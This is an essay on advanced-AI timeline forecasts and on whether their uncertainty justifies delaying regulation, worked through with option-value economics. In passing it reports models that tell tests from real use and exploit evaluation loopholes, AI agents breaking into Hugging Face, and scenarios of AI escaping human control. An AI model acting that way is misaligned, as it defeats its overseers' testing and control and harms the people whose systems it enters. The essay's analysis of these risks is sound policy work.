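# Forecast uncertainty as a reason to delay policy on advanced AI

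## What AI forecasts say and why their ranges are wide

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability or effect. Most timelines concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses people at all or almost all cognitive tasks, although nearly every forecaster defines it slightly differently. Some forecasters ask instead about transformative AI, which is AI powerful enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. Others ask about superintelligence, which is AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field. The dates come from surveys of researchers, forecasting websites and panels, and models that extend measured trends in what AI can do.

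Forecasts of advanced AI disagree by decades. In November 2026, several well-known forecasters thought AI might well overtake the best human experts within a year or two. Earlier that year, an expert panel gave a median of 2050 for a related milestone. Opponents of immediate regulation often cite this spread as a reason to wait. Judging their argument requires knowing what the forecasts claim, which is hard to tell from the headline years alone.

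### How to read a forecast

A full timeline is a probability distribution over the years in which the event could happen, perhaps with some probability that it never happens. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at the AI Futures Project and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes his forecasts this way. The philosopher Toby Ord reproduces Kokotajlo's distribution for AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks" in *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026).

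The mode of Kokotajlo's distribution, its single most likely year, is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that such AI will exist by then. His median, the date by which he puts the chance at 50%, is 2030. His 10th percentile, the date by which he gives a 10% chance, falls in 2027, and his 90th percentile falls somewhere after 2050. Those two dates mark the ends of his 80% interval, and he gives a 20% chance that the true date falls outside it.

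The distribution is lopsided because AI of this kind cannot arrive before today but could take a very long time. Much of the probability falls in the next few years, and the rest trails off over a long period. Kokotajlo's probability that it will have arrived rises by 40 percentage points between 2027 and 2030, then takes more than twenty years to rise another 40. A single year therefore summarizes the distribution poorly. The mode is 2028, but the AI will probably not have arrived by then. The median is hardly better, because most people who hear "four years" take it to mean three to five, as Ord points out, while Kokotajlo puts a tenth of the probability beyond 2050. Even the 80% interval doesn't show how much of the probability is concentrated in the early years.

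Probabilities by date are more useful. Kokotajlo's distribution, grouped by American presidential term, gives 28% to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to everything later. On these figures, an official who planned only for the most likely term would have about a two in three chance of planning for the wrong one.

Suppose the current term ends in January 2029 and no such AI exists. The 28% chance Kokotajlo gave to its arrival by then drops out, and the remaining 72% is rescaled to 100%. The next term's share rises from 35% to 35/72, or 49%, and the median moves from 2030 to about the start of 2033. Both changes follow from his original forecast, even if he hasn't changed his mind about anything. The lack of such AI by 2029 would be only weak evidence against that forecast, since he gave that outcome a 72% chance.

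### Where forecasters stand

Kokotajlo did change his mind, but in the other direction. In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. In response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which Kokotajlo co-wrote, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This is AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The update gave a 35–65% chance of AI better than top experts at virtually everything before 2028, up from between 10% and 27% in the distribution in Ord's essay.

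Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel read the METR findings in much the same way. Earlier in 2026 Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) he expects it by 2030. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is less persuaded, as he explained to Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation published on 27 November. The most distant dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which surveyed AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

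| Forecaster | What has to arrive | When | Condition attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, Nov 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Jurkovic, Nov 2026 | Superintelligence | Median "perhaps" early 2028 | No interventions to slow development |
| Patel, Nov 2026 | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly 2027 | None stated |
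| Ord, 2026 | AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away | None stated |
| Erdil, in Patel, Nov 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | None stated |
| Forecasting Research Institute, Apr–May 2026 | A commercial system that beats 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Experts: median 2050, 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065. Superforecasters: median 2047 | Most of the panel agrees before 2100 that such a system exists |

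The panel's 2050 is easy to misquote. Panelists first gave the chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and the median expert said 80%. Only then, supposing that this happens, did they give a year. Multiply the two answers and the chance of AGI is about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the median without the supposition in the late 2050s. (The product of two medians is only a rough guide to what a typical panelist believes.)

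A forecast of what a panel will agree on also differs from a forecast of the event, and agreement may lag the event by years. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised this problem with another of the panel's questions, which asked what share of panelists in 2030 would describe progress as "rapid". The post objected to treating the answers as the probability of rapid progress. The survey team corrected its wording but maintained that its main findings stood.

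The panel's timing and record both affect how much weight its forecasts deserve. It answered in April and May, six months before the METR findings, and it has tended to underestimate progress on shorter-term questions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too fast. In an earlier round of the panel, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, AI also outpaced most panelists' near-term expectations on benchmarks. During the 2026 survey, METR found that a new Anthropic model had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours. The median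 expert had expected the record to be 3.4 hours at the end of the year.

That is a reason to move the panel's dates somewhat earlier, but it is hard to say by how much, because doing well on a coding benchmark is far from outperforming professionals in every desk job. The forecasters who expect faster progress have also changed their estimates. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* shows Kokotajlo, Lifland and Jurkovic moving their forecasts later during 2025, then Kokotajlo and Lifland moving theirs earlier in 2026. Less than three months before the METR findings, the most aggressive version of their model assigned a probability of under 4% to an acceleration as large as the one they then inferred.

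### Three sources of width

Part of the spread in AI forecasts comes from how survey questions are worded. In their 2023 survey of AI researchers, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, with several colleagues, asked some respondents when machines would outperform people at every task, and others when every occupation would be fully automatable. The dates for a 50% chance were 2047 and 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so it is hard to see what besides the wording could explain most of the 69-year gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the standing weaknesses of expert surveys, along with selection bias and anchoring.

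The forecasts in the table also use different definitions. The panel counts a system as AGI only if it is on sale, affordable and better than strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Jurkovic's superintelligence could exist only inside one company's data centre. The gap between 2028 and 2050 therefore overstates how far the two sides disagree, though nobody has measured by how much. Ord also mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* that argued AI had already reached AGI.

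Even when forecasters use the same definition, they disagree because they hold different models of how AI progresses. Erdil and Kokotajlo differ mainly over the chance of what some call a software-only singularity, in which AI improves AI research while the stock of chips and outside data stays roughly fixed. The better AI then improves the research further, and this continues long enough to fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.

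Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, places the dispute at the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts in every field. People with long timelines expect progress to stall there for lack of data from outside AI research. METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research, so its report gives someone who held that view before November no reason to drop it. Kokotajlo replies that weaknesses such as AI's need for so much data will disappear once research accelerates, but this is a prediction and could be wrong.

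Tadepalli also questions how much AI has accelerated progress. Anthropic may have given its researchers more computing power for experiments, which would also speed up progress. Some of the estimates rest on staff polls, which are imprecise. In October 2026, Anthropic employees reported that AI made their work up to 12 times faster. But when OpenAI asked its researchers how much computing power or how many colleagues they would give up to keep the newest models, their answers implied a speed-up of about 1.3 times.

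Small modelling choices can move a forecast date a long way. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. A company with such an AI would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The method tracks the length of task that AI can handle and estimates when it will reach the length an automated coder needs. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which shortens the remaining wait by more than a quarter if growth is steadily exponential. He also cut the required length from three years of human work to one, which removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3), or roughly another six months at the new rate.

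Nobody knows what that required length is. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that perhaps no finite length would be enough. They also say that people disagree strongly over whether the trend is speeding up, which leads to "vastly different predictions". Even colleagues can disagree widely. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines* recorded that Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who both worked at that research institute, gave dates for key milestones that differed by factors of two or three.

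Each forecaster is also uncertain. Even with one definition and one model, Kokotajlo's 80% interval spanned more than twenty years. Ord compares Kokotajlo's 2023 forecast of when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs with those of Erdil and Ajeya Cotra, another AI forecaster. Their medians were very different, but each distribution was so broad that the three overlapped considerably. Even if we knew which expert had the best model, that expert's range would still be wide.

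Different parts of the range will therefore narrow for different reasons. Agreeing on a definition takes little effort and no new evidence about AI. Measurements like METR's can narrow the dispute over AI research, but not the one over what comes after it. The uncertainty within each view may last until the event is close.

### Date, harm and remedy

A timeline estimates only when advanced AI will arrive. The case for a policy also depends on how much harm the AI would do and whether the policy would prevent it, and a person can be confident about any one of these while doubting the others.

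Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises the views of Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Christiano gives a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. He gives a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. He proposes pausing progress on frontier AI algorithms until security and alignment (getting AI to do what people intend) are ready. A critic could accept the 1 in 3 estimate but reject both his estimate of disaster and the pause he proposes.

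Opinions on harm vary at least as much as opinions on dates. Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of AI researchers, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The rest gave less than 10%, which is less than a fifth of Christiano's estimate, though the questions differed. By contrast, Erdil's and Kokotajlo's estimates of the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 differ by only a factor of two or three.

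Even a firm date for the arrival of advanced AI would leave its effects uncertain. In METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey run with the Forecasting Research Institute, 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters predicted what would follow if AI reached certain levels of ability at AI research. Even under that assumption, they disagreed about the consequences.

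Large effects could also come before AGI does. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave, on average, a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would match or exceed that of agriculture. Their answers on AGI imply only about a 20% chance that it will arrive by 2039. The comparison is rough because the first figure is an average and the second comes from medians, but many of these experts evidently expect upheaval before AI meets the panel's definition of AGI.

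Forecast dates do not determine people's views on policy either. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, yet he and Kokotajlo agreed that the gap between their probabilities was not huge and that society needs a plan in either case. They also disagreed about harm, in particular how AIs far more capable than humans would treat people. Jurkovic shares Kokotajlo's urgency about the date and wants a pause or a sharp slowdown within 6 to 12 months. But Jurkovic recommends lobbying the federal government for one only if there is an incident about ten times as severe as the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and until then would direct the effort at AI companies and the state of California.

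## The argument from uncertainty to waiting, premise by premise

A wide spread of dates does not by itself make a case for waiting. Getting from "nobody knows when" to "not yet" takes three further claims, and in its strongest form the argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can say when dangerous AI capabilities will arrive.
2. Acting too early is costly and may entrench bad rules.
3. Better information will come if governments wait.
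4. It will come early enough to act on.

The conclusion is that governments should defer. The last two premises give waiting its option value, which is the benefit of keeping a choice open until people know more. If both are true, a government that waits gives up little, because it can adopt the same rules later and design them better. Few people defend all four premises. Most defend one or two, and some of the best support for them comes from people who already back certain AI laws.

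### Nobody can say when

People who want to halt AI accept this premise as readily as people who oppose regulating it. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, acknowledges that nobody knows the date and concludes that people must "be able to act from a position of uncertainty".

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, extend the doubt about dates to the probability of human extinction from AI. Forecasters usually justify a probability with past cases, a theory or a track record, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these works for extinction from AI. Nothing resembling it has happened before, so forecasters cannot count past cases as an insurer counts accidents among similar drivers. They also have no theory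 of technological progress and governance comparable to the physics that astronomers combine with the record of small asteroid impacts to estimate the chance of a large one. That leaves personal judgement, which varies enormously. In a months-long tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2022, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

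They argue that track records cannot settle who is right, because ordinary scoring barely penalises people who exaggerate rare risks. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their forecasts differ on about one question in a hundred. The average gap between their scores under the standard logarithmic rule is of the order of 0.01², while chance variation in that average shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions. The better forecaster would therefore need roughly 1/0.01⁴, or a hundred million, questions to have a 95% chance of scoring higher.

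That figure assumes the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out and about 100,000 questions would be enough. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. Such exaggeration is therefore hard to detect, but Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in calling it "empirically undetectable". Their more basic objection, that skill at forecasting other rare events may not carry over to AI, still stands.

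They are concerned with legitimacy as well as accuracy. A government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, and they do not think a guess is good enough. For instance, restricting the release of open AI models would definitely burden the people who use them, while the harm it is meant to prevent is speculative. This is a serious objection to treating a small probability multiplied by billions of lives as enough to settle the question.

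But their essay supports waiting less strongly than its title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor concede at the outset that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late. They oppose restrictions on AI development, but they want governments to adopt measures that would help even if the risk were negligible, and to respond faster to new evidence. They also think people can usefully forecast well-defined AI milestones. Officials have options even without a trustworthy probability. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) recommends ways of handling uncertainty about AI that don't require one.

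### Acting too early is costly

Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, is a useful source for this premise because he does not doubt the technology. He puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90%. In September 2025 he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that "regulation invites path dependency". Lawmakers worried about rogue AI might overlook the concentration of power in a few companies. They might set thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model, which Ball expects to become outdated, when they should have regulated companies as a whole. Or they might create an agency that interest groups then capture to protect jobs from AI.

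Ball's best example is open models, which anyone can download and run. If an AI company came to be worth $50 trillion, widely available models might be an important check on its power, and a law that had discouraged them would have helped create the danger of unchecked power. Ball admits that open models may turn out to be a terrible idea, but he thinks nobody knows enough yet to say.

In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024) argues that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's "marginal risk", meaning a new class of risk that existing computer systems do not pose and that requires a new kind of policy. Until then, existing law continues to apply to AI as it does to other software. He warns that badly aimed rules, such as mandatory backdoors in phones and encryption, can make people less safe. In a later a16z podcast, *How Should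 AI Be Regulated?*, he and two colleagues argue for regulating harmful uses of AI and leaving its development alone until people understand the marginal risks better.

Casado is a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. Fortune (2024) described him as a particularly forceful opponent of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing for large models. His financial interest is a good reason to check his evidence, but it does not show that he is insincere. People without his stake share his concerns.

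Leaving AI alone also creates path dependence, which is a problem for this premise. Companies build products and customers come to rely on them, which gives both reasons to resist controls later. A $50 trillion company would be much harder to regulate than the smaller company it grew from, so Ball's own example also counts against delay. He holds that policy requires more confidence than a private bet because a government imposes its guess on millions of people. That justifies care with sweeping measures, but it is a poor reason to put off modest ones, and Ball agrees. He favours transparency requirements and whistleblower protections now because they would help in almost any future.

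Waiting can also prolong uncertainty over future rules, which opponents of regulation complain about. In the a16z podcast, Casado and his colleagues argue that this uncertainty already discourages companies from releasing open models and favours rivals with more resources.

### Better information will come

Casado supports this premise with two false alarms. Many people thought OpenAI's GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, but companies have since run far more powerful models for years, and by his account these have had minimal effects on security threats. Many also feared that deepfakes would skew the 2024 US presidential election, but he found no meaningful example of this. Lawmakers who had acted on either fear would probably have regulated the wrong thing.

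These cases show that time can settle a question about a particular model or event. They are weak evidence about more capable models, and the evidence has changed since he wrote in December 2024. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that over 100 experts helped to produce, reports that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It also reports that evidence grew that year that criminals and state-backed groups were using AI in cyberattacks.

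The same events are good evidence that waiting can be informative. Ball opposed SB 1047 in 2024. After seeing what the new "reasoning models" could do, he changed his mind and supported its successor, SB 53, in 2025. This is how people who favour waiting hope it will work.

But the evidence may not keep improving. Bengio and colleagues found that reliable safety testing before release had become harder, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A dangerous capability could therefore go undetected. They also note that developers have incentives to withhold important information. Governments can compensate by funding better tests and requiring companies to disclose what they find, but doing so is already a form of regulation.

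What people are waiting to learn also matters, because measurements like METR's give evidence about the pace of AI research but don't show what comes after it.

### It will come early enough

The case for waiting depends heavily on the premise that information will arrive while there is still time to use it, because information that arrives later has no option value.

History gives it some support. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article covering about forty years of environmental and safety regulation, describes a pattern in which controls lag behind a technology and then catch up. Millions of dirty cars were on the road before governments made manufacturers clean them up. Supporters of regulation often lose at first, but their case gets easier to make as the harm grows and the remedies improve. Ball argues that we can expect time with AI too, because bringing it into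 the physical economy requires new equipment and infrastructure, which take decades to build.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* acknowledges that catching up works only if the damage is neither sudden nor irreversible. The article counts nuclear power and civil aviation among the successes even though their accidents can be catastrophic, but operators in those industries built in several layers of safety and tracked minor failures closely instead of relying on catching up. The hardest risks to manage have included those from "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", which describes general-purpose AI rather well.

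The article builds on the work of David Collingridge, who in 1980 described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new and easy to control, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). To keep control possible, he recommended keeping several technical options open, making decisions that people could later correct, and managing how entrenched a technology becomes. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies the dilemma to AI and likewise treats it as a reason for rules that adapt to new evidence.

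The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Measures based on limited evidence "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary", but waiting for stronger evidence "could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible", for instance if AI capabilities leap suddenly. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too soon risks "entrenching ineffective interventions" and that waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The newer wording makes early mistakes sound more lasting and drops the warning that mitigation could become impossible. Neither edition recommends a particular policy.

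Collingridge worried that people would come to depend on a technology before they understood it. The evidence dilemma also covers harm that arrives too quickly for anyone to respond. Both could happen with AI. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives the example of a vulnerability in a widely used automated trading tool. A regulator who acts early, on limited information, might prevent the damage, but by the time fuller information is available, the harm may have spread too far for any intervention to work.

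Ord's Forethought essay calls waiting for the uncertainty to resolve one of two common policy mistakes. He thinks it very unlikely to resolve until the events arrive, when governments will have time only for "knee-jerk responses". In his view, an official who waits is in effect choosing one of the bluntest and least effective options. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, reaches a similar conclusion in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), an essay for TIME. He puts the chance that superhuman AI kills everyone at about 50%, a rough estimate that reflects how many basic questions about AI remain open. He expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course, and he wants to pause AI development now.

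A supporter of waiting could reply that less capable AI might cause smaller disasters first, and that these warnings would persuade governments to act. *Will there be warning shots?*, also on the book's website, disputes this, arguing that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet. Each attempt to escape human control might be only slightly more competent than the last, and so might seem unremarkable until one succeeded.

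Ord and Irving are also making predictions, which may be too pessimistic. The METR findings of November 2026 led several forecasters to revise their dates before the event they were forecasting occurred, but the new dates were earlier. Someone who learns that AI may arrive in 2027 instead of 2030 has better information but three fewer years to use it.

How much warning is needed depends on a measure's lead time, the time between deciding on it and having it in force. A year's warning is enough for a rule that takes six months to introduce, but too short if the rule takes three years. The premise may therefore hold for an order to report incidents but not for an international treaty. The *International AI Safety Report* suggests that early warning systems could ease the dilemma, in some cases by triggering specific measures when new evidence of risk appears. These systems would still have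 to detect the danger early enough for the measures to take effect.

### What uncertainty alone can support

Uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive does not by itself justify planning only for a late arrival. AI might arrive late, which would make early regulation wasteful, but it might also arrive soon, which would make delay dangerous. Anyone who argues for waiting therefore has to defend the other premises too, because the same appeal to uncertainty could be used to argue for acting early.

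Ord also warns against choosing whichever credible date suits you. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as if it won't erupt because the experts consider that outcome credible too. No eruption is the most likely outcome, but that doesn't justify ignoring the chance of one. Officials are in much the same position with Kokotajlo's forecast from earlier in 2026, which gives a 28% chance of arrival during the current presidential term.

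The analogy is imperfect. Volcanologists can study past eruptions, but Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody has comparable grounds for a probability of catastrophe from AI. The mayor knows that evacuation works, while nobody knows how well most proposed AI policies would work. Ord's forecast is also less alarming than his volcano, since he gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving in the next *five* years. These differences affect how much the mayor, or a government, should do, but they don't make it reasonable to treat an unknown chance as zero.

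The same point limits what supporters of a pause can claim. Open questions about AI do not show that advanced AI will arrive soon or that a pause would help. Irving's case also depends on his views about how AI could kill people and what a pause could achieve.

In a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, Aryeh Englander applied this reasoning to their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. If nobody can estimate that risk reliably, Englander asked, how can they be confident about what would increase it? Englander accepted their proposal to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but wanted those policies to also help if the risk is high.

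Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who want to restrict others' freedom should bear the burden of proof, which is a reason to treat the two sides differently. This is a reasonable default for a liberal government. It determines who has to make the case, but it isn't evidence about when advanced AI will arrive. If the danger is real, a decision not to restrict AI also imposes that danger on people who never agreed to it.

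### Doing nothing, studying first and deferring a measure

"Waiting" can mean different policies. One is to do nothing, which would mean learning only what companies choose to publish and not preparing to act faster later. That policy is the least likely to produce better information, or to produce it in time. Neither Casado nor Ball defends doing nothing. Casado wants research into marginal risk and continued enforcement of existing law, and Ball supports several new measures.

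Governments can instead study the problem first, which takes money and often legal powers. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarised a proposal by the research organisation RAND for how the United States should approach superintelligence. RAND advises the government to keep all options open, because so much about the next phase of AI is unknown, and to start spending now to make that possible. The government would develop ways to see what the most advanced AI systems can do and to verify compliance with possible international agreements, build up regulatory expertise, and prepare "break-glass plans" for a crisis. This work would produce information and shorten lead times, making the last two premises more likely to be true.

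A government can also defer one measure while adopting others. It might postpone a licensing system but require companies to publish their safety plans immediately. The argument for postponing must then be about licensing specifically: what it would cost, how hard it would be to reverse, how long it would take to introduce and what evidence would justify it. People dispute how much evidence is enough, but without some answer a deferral meant to be temporary can last indefinitely. Casado would wait for "a reasonable understanding" of marginal risk but does not specify what would count as one.

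## When waiting pays: a worked analysis

Delaying a single measure, such as a licensing system, makes sense if the delay's benefits outweigh its risks. Economists have studied that trade-off since the 1970s, and their work is the best theoretical support for waiting. They began with wild land, where development was irreversible and the cautious choice was to hold off. Applied to AI, the same reasoning can favour delaying either regulation or the technology, depending on which would be harder to undo.

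### Option value

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers land that people can develop but never restore, when they don't know how much they will later value it in its natural state. It shows that a planner who expects to learn more about that value should be slower to develop the land than one who ignores that prospect.

Suppose developing a valley is worth 55. If left wild, the valley will turn out to be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal odds, so its average value is 50. A planner who had to decide today would develop it. But if a study will reveal the true value next year, the planner can wait, then keep the valley wild if it is worth 100 and develop it if it is worth nothing. Waiting is worth (100 + 55)/2, or 77.5, on average, which is 22.5 more than developing now.

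The 22.5 is the option value, and it doesn't depend on the planner disliking risk. It falls to zero if no study is coming, or if the planner can undo the development, because starting early then loses nothing. The OECD credits the idea to Arrow and Fisher (1974) and Claude Henry (1974), and it also says that option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) showed that this kind of option value cannot exceed the value of the information itself, so a government gets no option value from waiting if it learns nothing useful in the meantime.

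If a year's delay also costs the planner 10 in lost income, the net gain from waiting falls to 12.5. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates the value of learning from the net value of postponing, both of which economists had been calling option value. Someone who argues for waiting based only on the value of learning leaves out the losses from delay.

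### Irreversibility on both sides

Regulation, like developing the valley, can be hard to reverse. Companies spend money on compliance that they can't recover, agencies hire staff and gain defenders, and research that a rule discourages may never happen. The OECD's example of a sunk cost is a fishing fleet, which is of little use for anything but fishing. The more of a measure's cost is sunk, the stronger the case for waiting.

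But the harm that the measure would prevent may also be irreversible. Weitzman (2009) describes this problem for climate policy in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. Accumulated greenhouse gases might prove a hugely expensive, irreversible mistake, but so might massive investment in clean technology that turns out to be partly unnecessary. Climate change is slow enough to allow some learning along the way, but the climate keeps responding to past emissions for centuries.

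AI presents the same difficulty. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) suggests that once language models are in use throughout secondary education, it may be impossible to withdraw them, even if they turn out to harm learning. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download can't recall the copies. A legislature can repeal an incident-reporting rule fairly easily, and companies will have lost mostly staff time, but a licensing agency would be much harder to abolish.

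Anyone who cites option value as a reason to wait therefore has to say which commitment they would postpone. Delaying a law on open models preserves the option of never passing one, but it may also remove the option of keeping a dangerous model off the internet.

### A rule for a single measure

Suppose a government can adopt a measure now or in a few years. The delay affects safety only if dangerous AI arrives after the measure would take effect if adopted now, but before it would take effect if deferred. If AI arrives earlier, neither version would be in force, and if it arrives later, either would be. Let *p* be the probability that it arrives in between.

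In that case, acting now averts some share *a* of the loss *L*, so its expected advantage is *p* × *a* × *L*. Waiting has an advantage of its own. The government might learn that it doesn't need the measure, or find a cheaper version, or at least pay later. If waiting saves a share *w* of the cost *C* on average, then the government should act now when

*p* × *a* × *L* > *w* × *C*

*L* should include only harm that a later measure couldn't repair. If a government can wait until next year to compensate the victims of an AI fraud, their losses add little to the case for acting this year.

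The following numbers are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them for a real policy. The loss is 100, the measure would avert 30% of it (*a* = 0.3), and waiting would save half the cost (*w* = 0.5).

| Chance *p* | Cost *C* | Expected gain from acting now | Expected saving from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | Act now |
| 25% | 40 | 7.5 | 20 | Wait |
| 5% | 5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | Wait |
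| 5% | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | Act now |

The same forecast can justify adopting one measure and deferring another. On these assumptions, the measure costing 5 should start now if *p* is above 8.3%, and the one costing 40 only if *p* is above 67%. Two officials who disagree about whether *p* is 10% or 40% should still agree to start the first measure now and defer the second.

The rule only compares adopting a measure now with adopting it later, and doesn't test whether the measure is worth its cost. The measure that costs 40 could avert at most 30 in losses, so at that price it isn't worth adopting even if AI is certain to arrive. Waiting makes sense for it only because the price might fall or the loss might turn out to be larger than 100.

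A high chance that AI arrives soon does not imply a high *p*. Someone who is certain that AI will arrive next year should put *p* at zero for a treaty that takes three years to negotiate, because the treaty would come too late even if negotiations started now. The early date is a reason to look for faster measures, but not by itself a reason to hurry the treaty.

The value of *w* depends on what the government does while it waits. Suppose a measure costs 20 and is worth having at some point. With *p* at 25%, the expected loss from waiting is 7.5. If waiting would save half the measure's cost, or 10, the government should wait. If waiting would save only a quarter, or 5, because nobody is running the studies that would show whether the measure is necessary, the government should start now. People who recommend waiting therefore undermine their own case if they oppose such research, because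 *w* is lower without it.

So far, the rule assumes that the deferred measure works no better than the early one. That is unfair to people who favour waiting, many of whom expect to design better rules later. Suppose there is a 70% chance that AI arrives late enough for the deferred version to work, and that by then the government will know how to avert 40% of the loss instead of 30%. The improvement is worth 0.7 × 0.1 × 100, or 7. If adopting the early version would rule out the improved one, that 7 counts in favour of waiting. The government should then defer the measure costing 5, because acting now gains 7.5 while waiting gains 9.5.

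If lawmakers can easily amend the early version, they get the improvement either way and the 7 drops out of the calculation. This makes Ball's worry about path dependency more precise. A law that is hard to change causes an additional loss equal to the value of the improvements it blocks, and that loss can exceed everything the law requires companies to spend. A supporter of early action can answer the objection by writing a law that expires or comes up for review, but this works only if legislatures do revise such laws.

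### What a wider forecast does

Someone who thinks AI might come in 2030 or in 2060 often has a stronger case for acting now than someone who is sure of 2038. Suppose a forecast follows a normal distribution centred on 2038, the median in Ord's Forethought essay, and a deferred measure couldn't be in force before 2031. With a standard deviation of 4 years, the chance that AI arrives before then is about 4%. With a standard deviation of 10 years, it is about 24%, even though the central date is the same.

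If the measure costing 5 could take effect immediately, adopting it now would become better than waiting. The expected gain from adopting it now would rise from 1.2 to 7.3, while the expected saving from waiting would stay at 2.5.

The 24% is too high because a normal distribution this wide puts about 14% of its probability before 2027, and transformative AI of Ord's kind hasn't arrived yet. Removing the years that have passed and rescaling the rest gives about 12% for the wide forecast and just under 4% for the narrow one. The gain from acting now is then 3.7, which still exceeds 2.5. If the measure needed a year to come into force, *p* would fall to just under 10% and the gain to 2.9, only slightly above 2.5. Widening the forecast still favours action here, but by much less than in the simple calculation.

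When the deadline falls after the median, widening the forecast has the opposite effect. The chance that AI arrives before 2045 falls from 96% to 76% as the standard deviation rises from 4 to 10 years, because the extra spread moves probability past the deadline. For a deadline of 2038, the median, the chance is 50% at any standard deviation.

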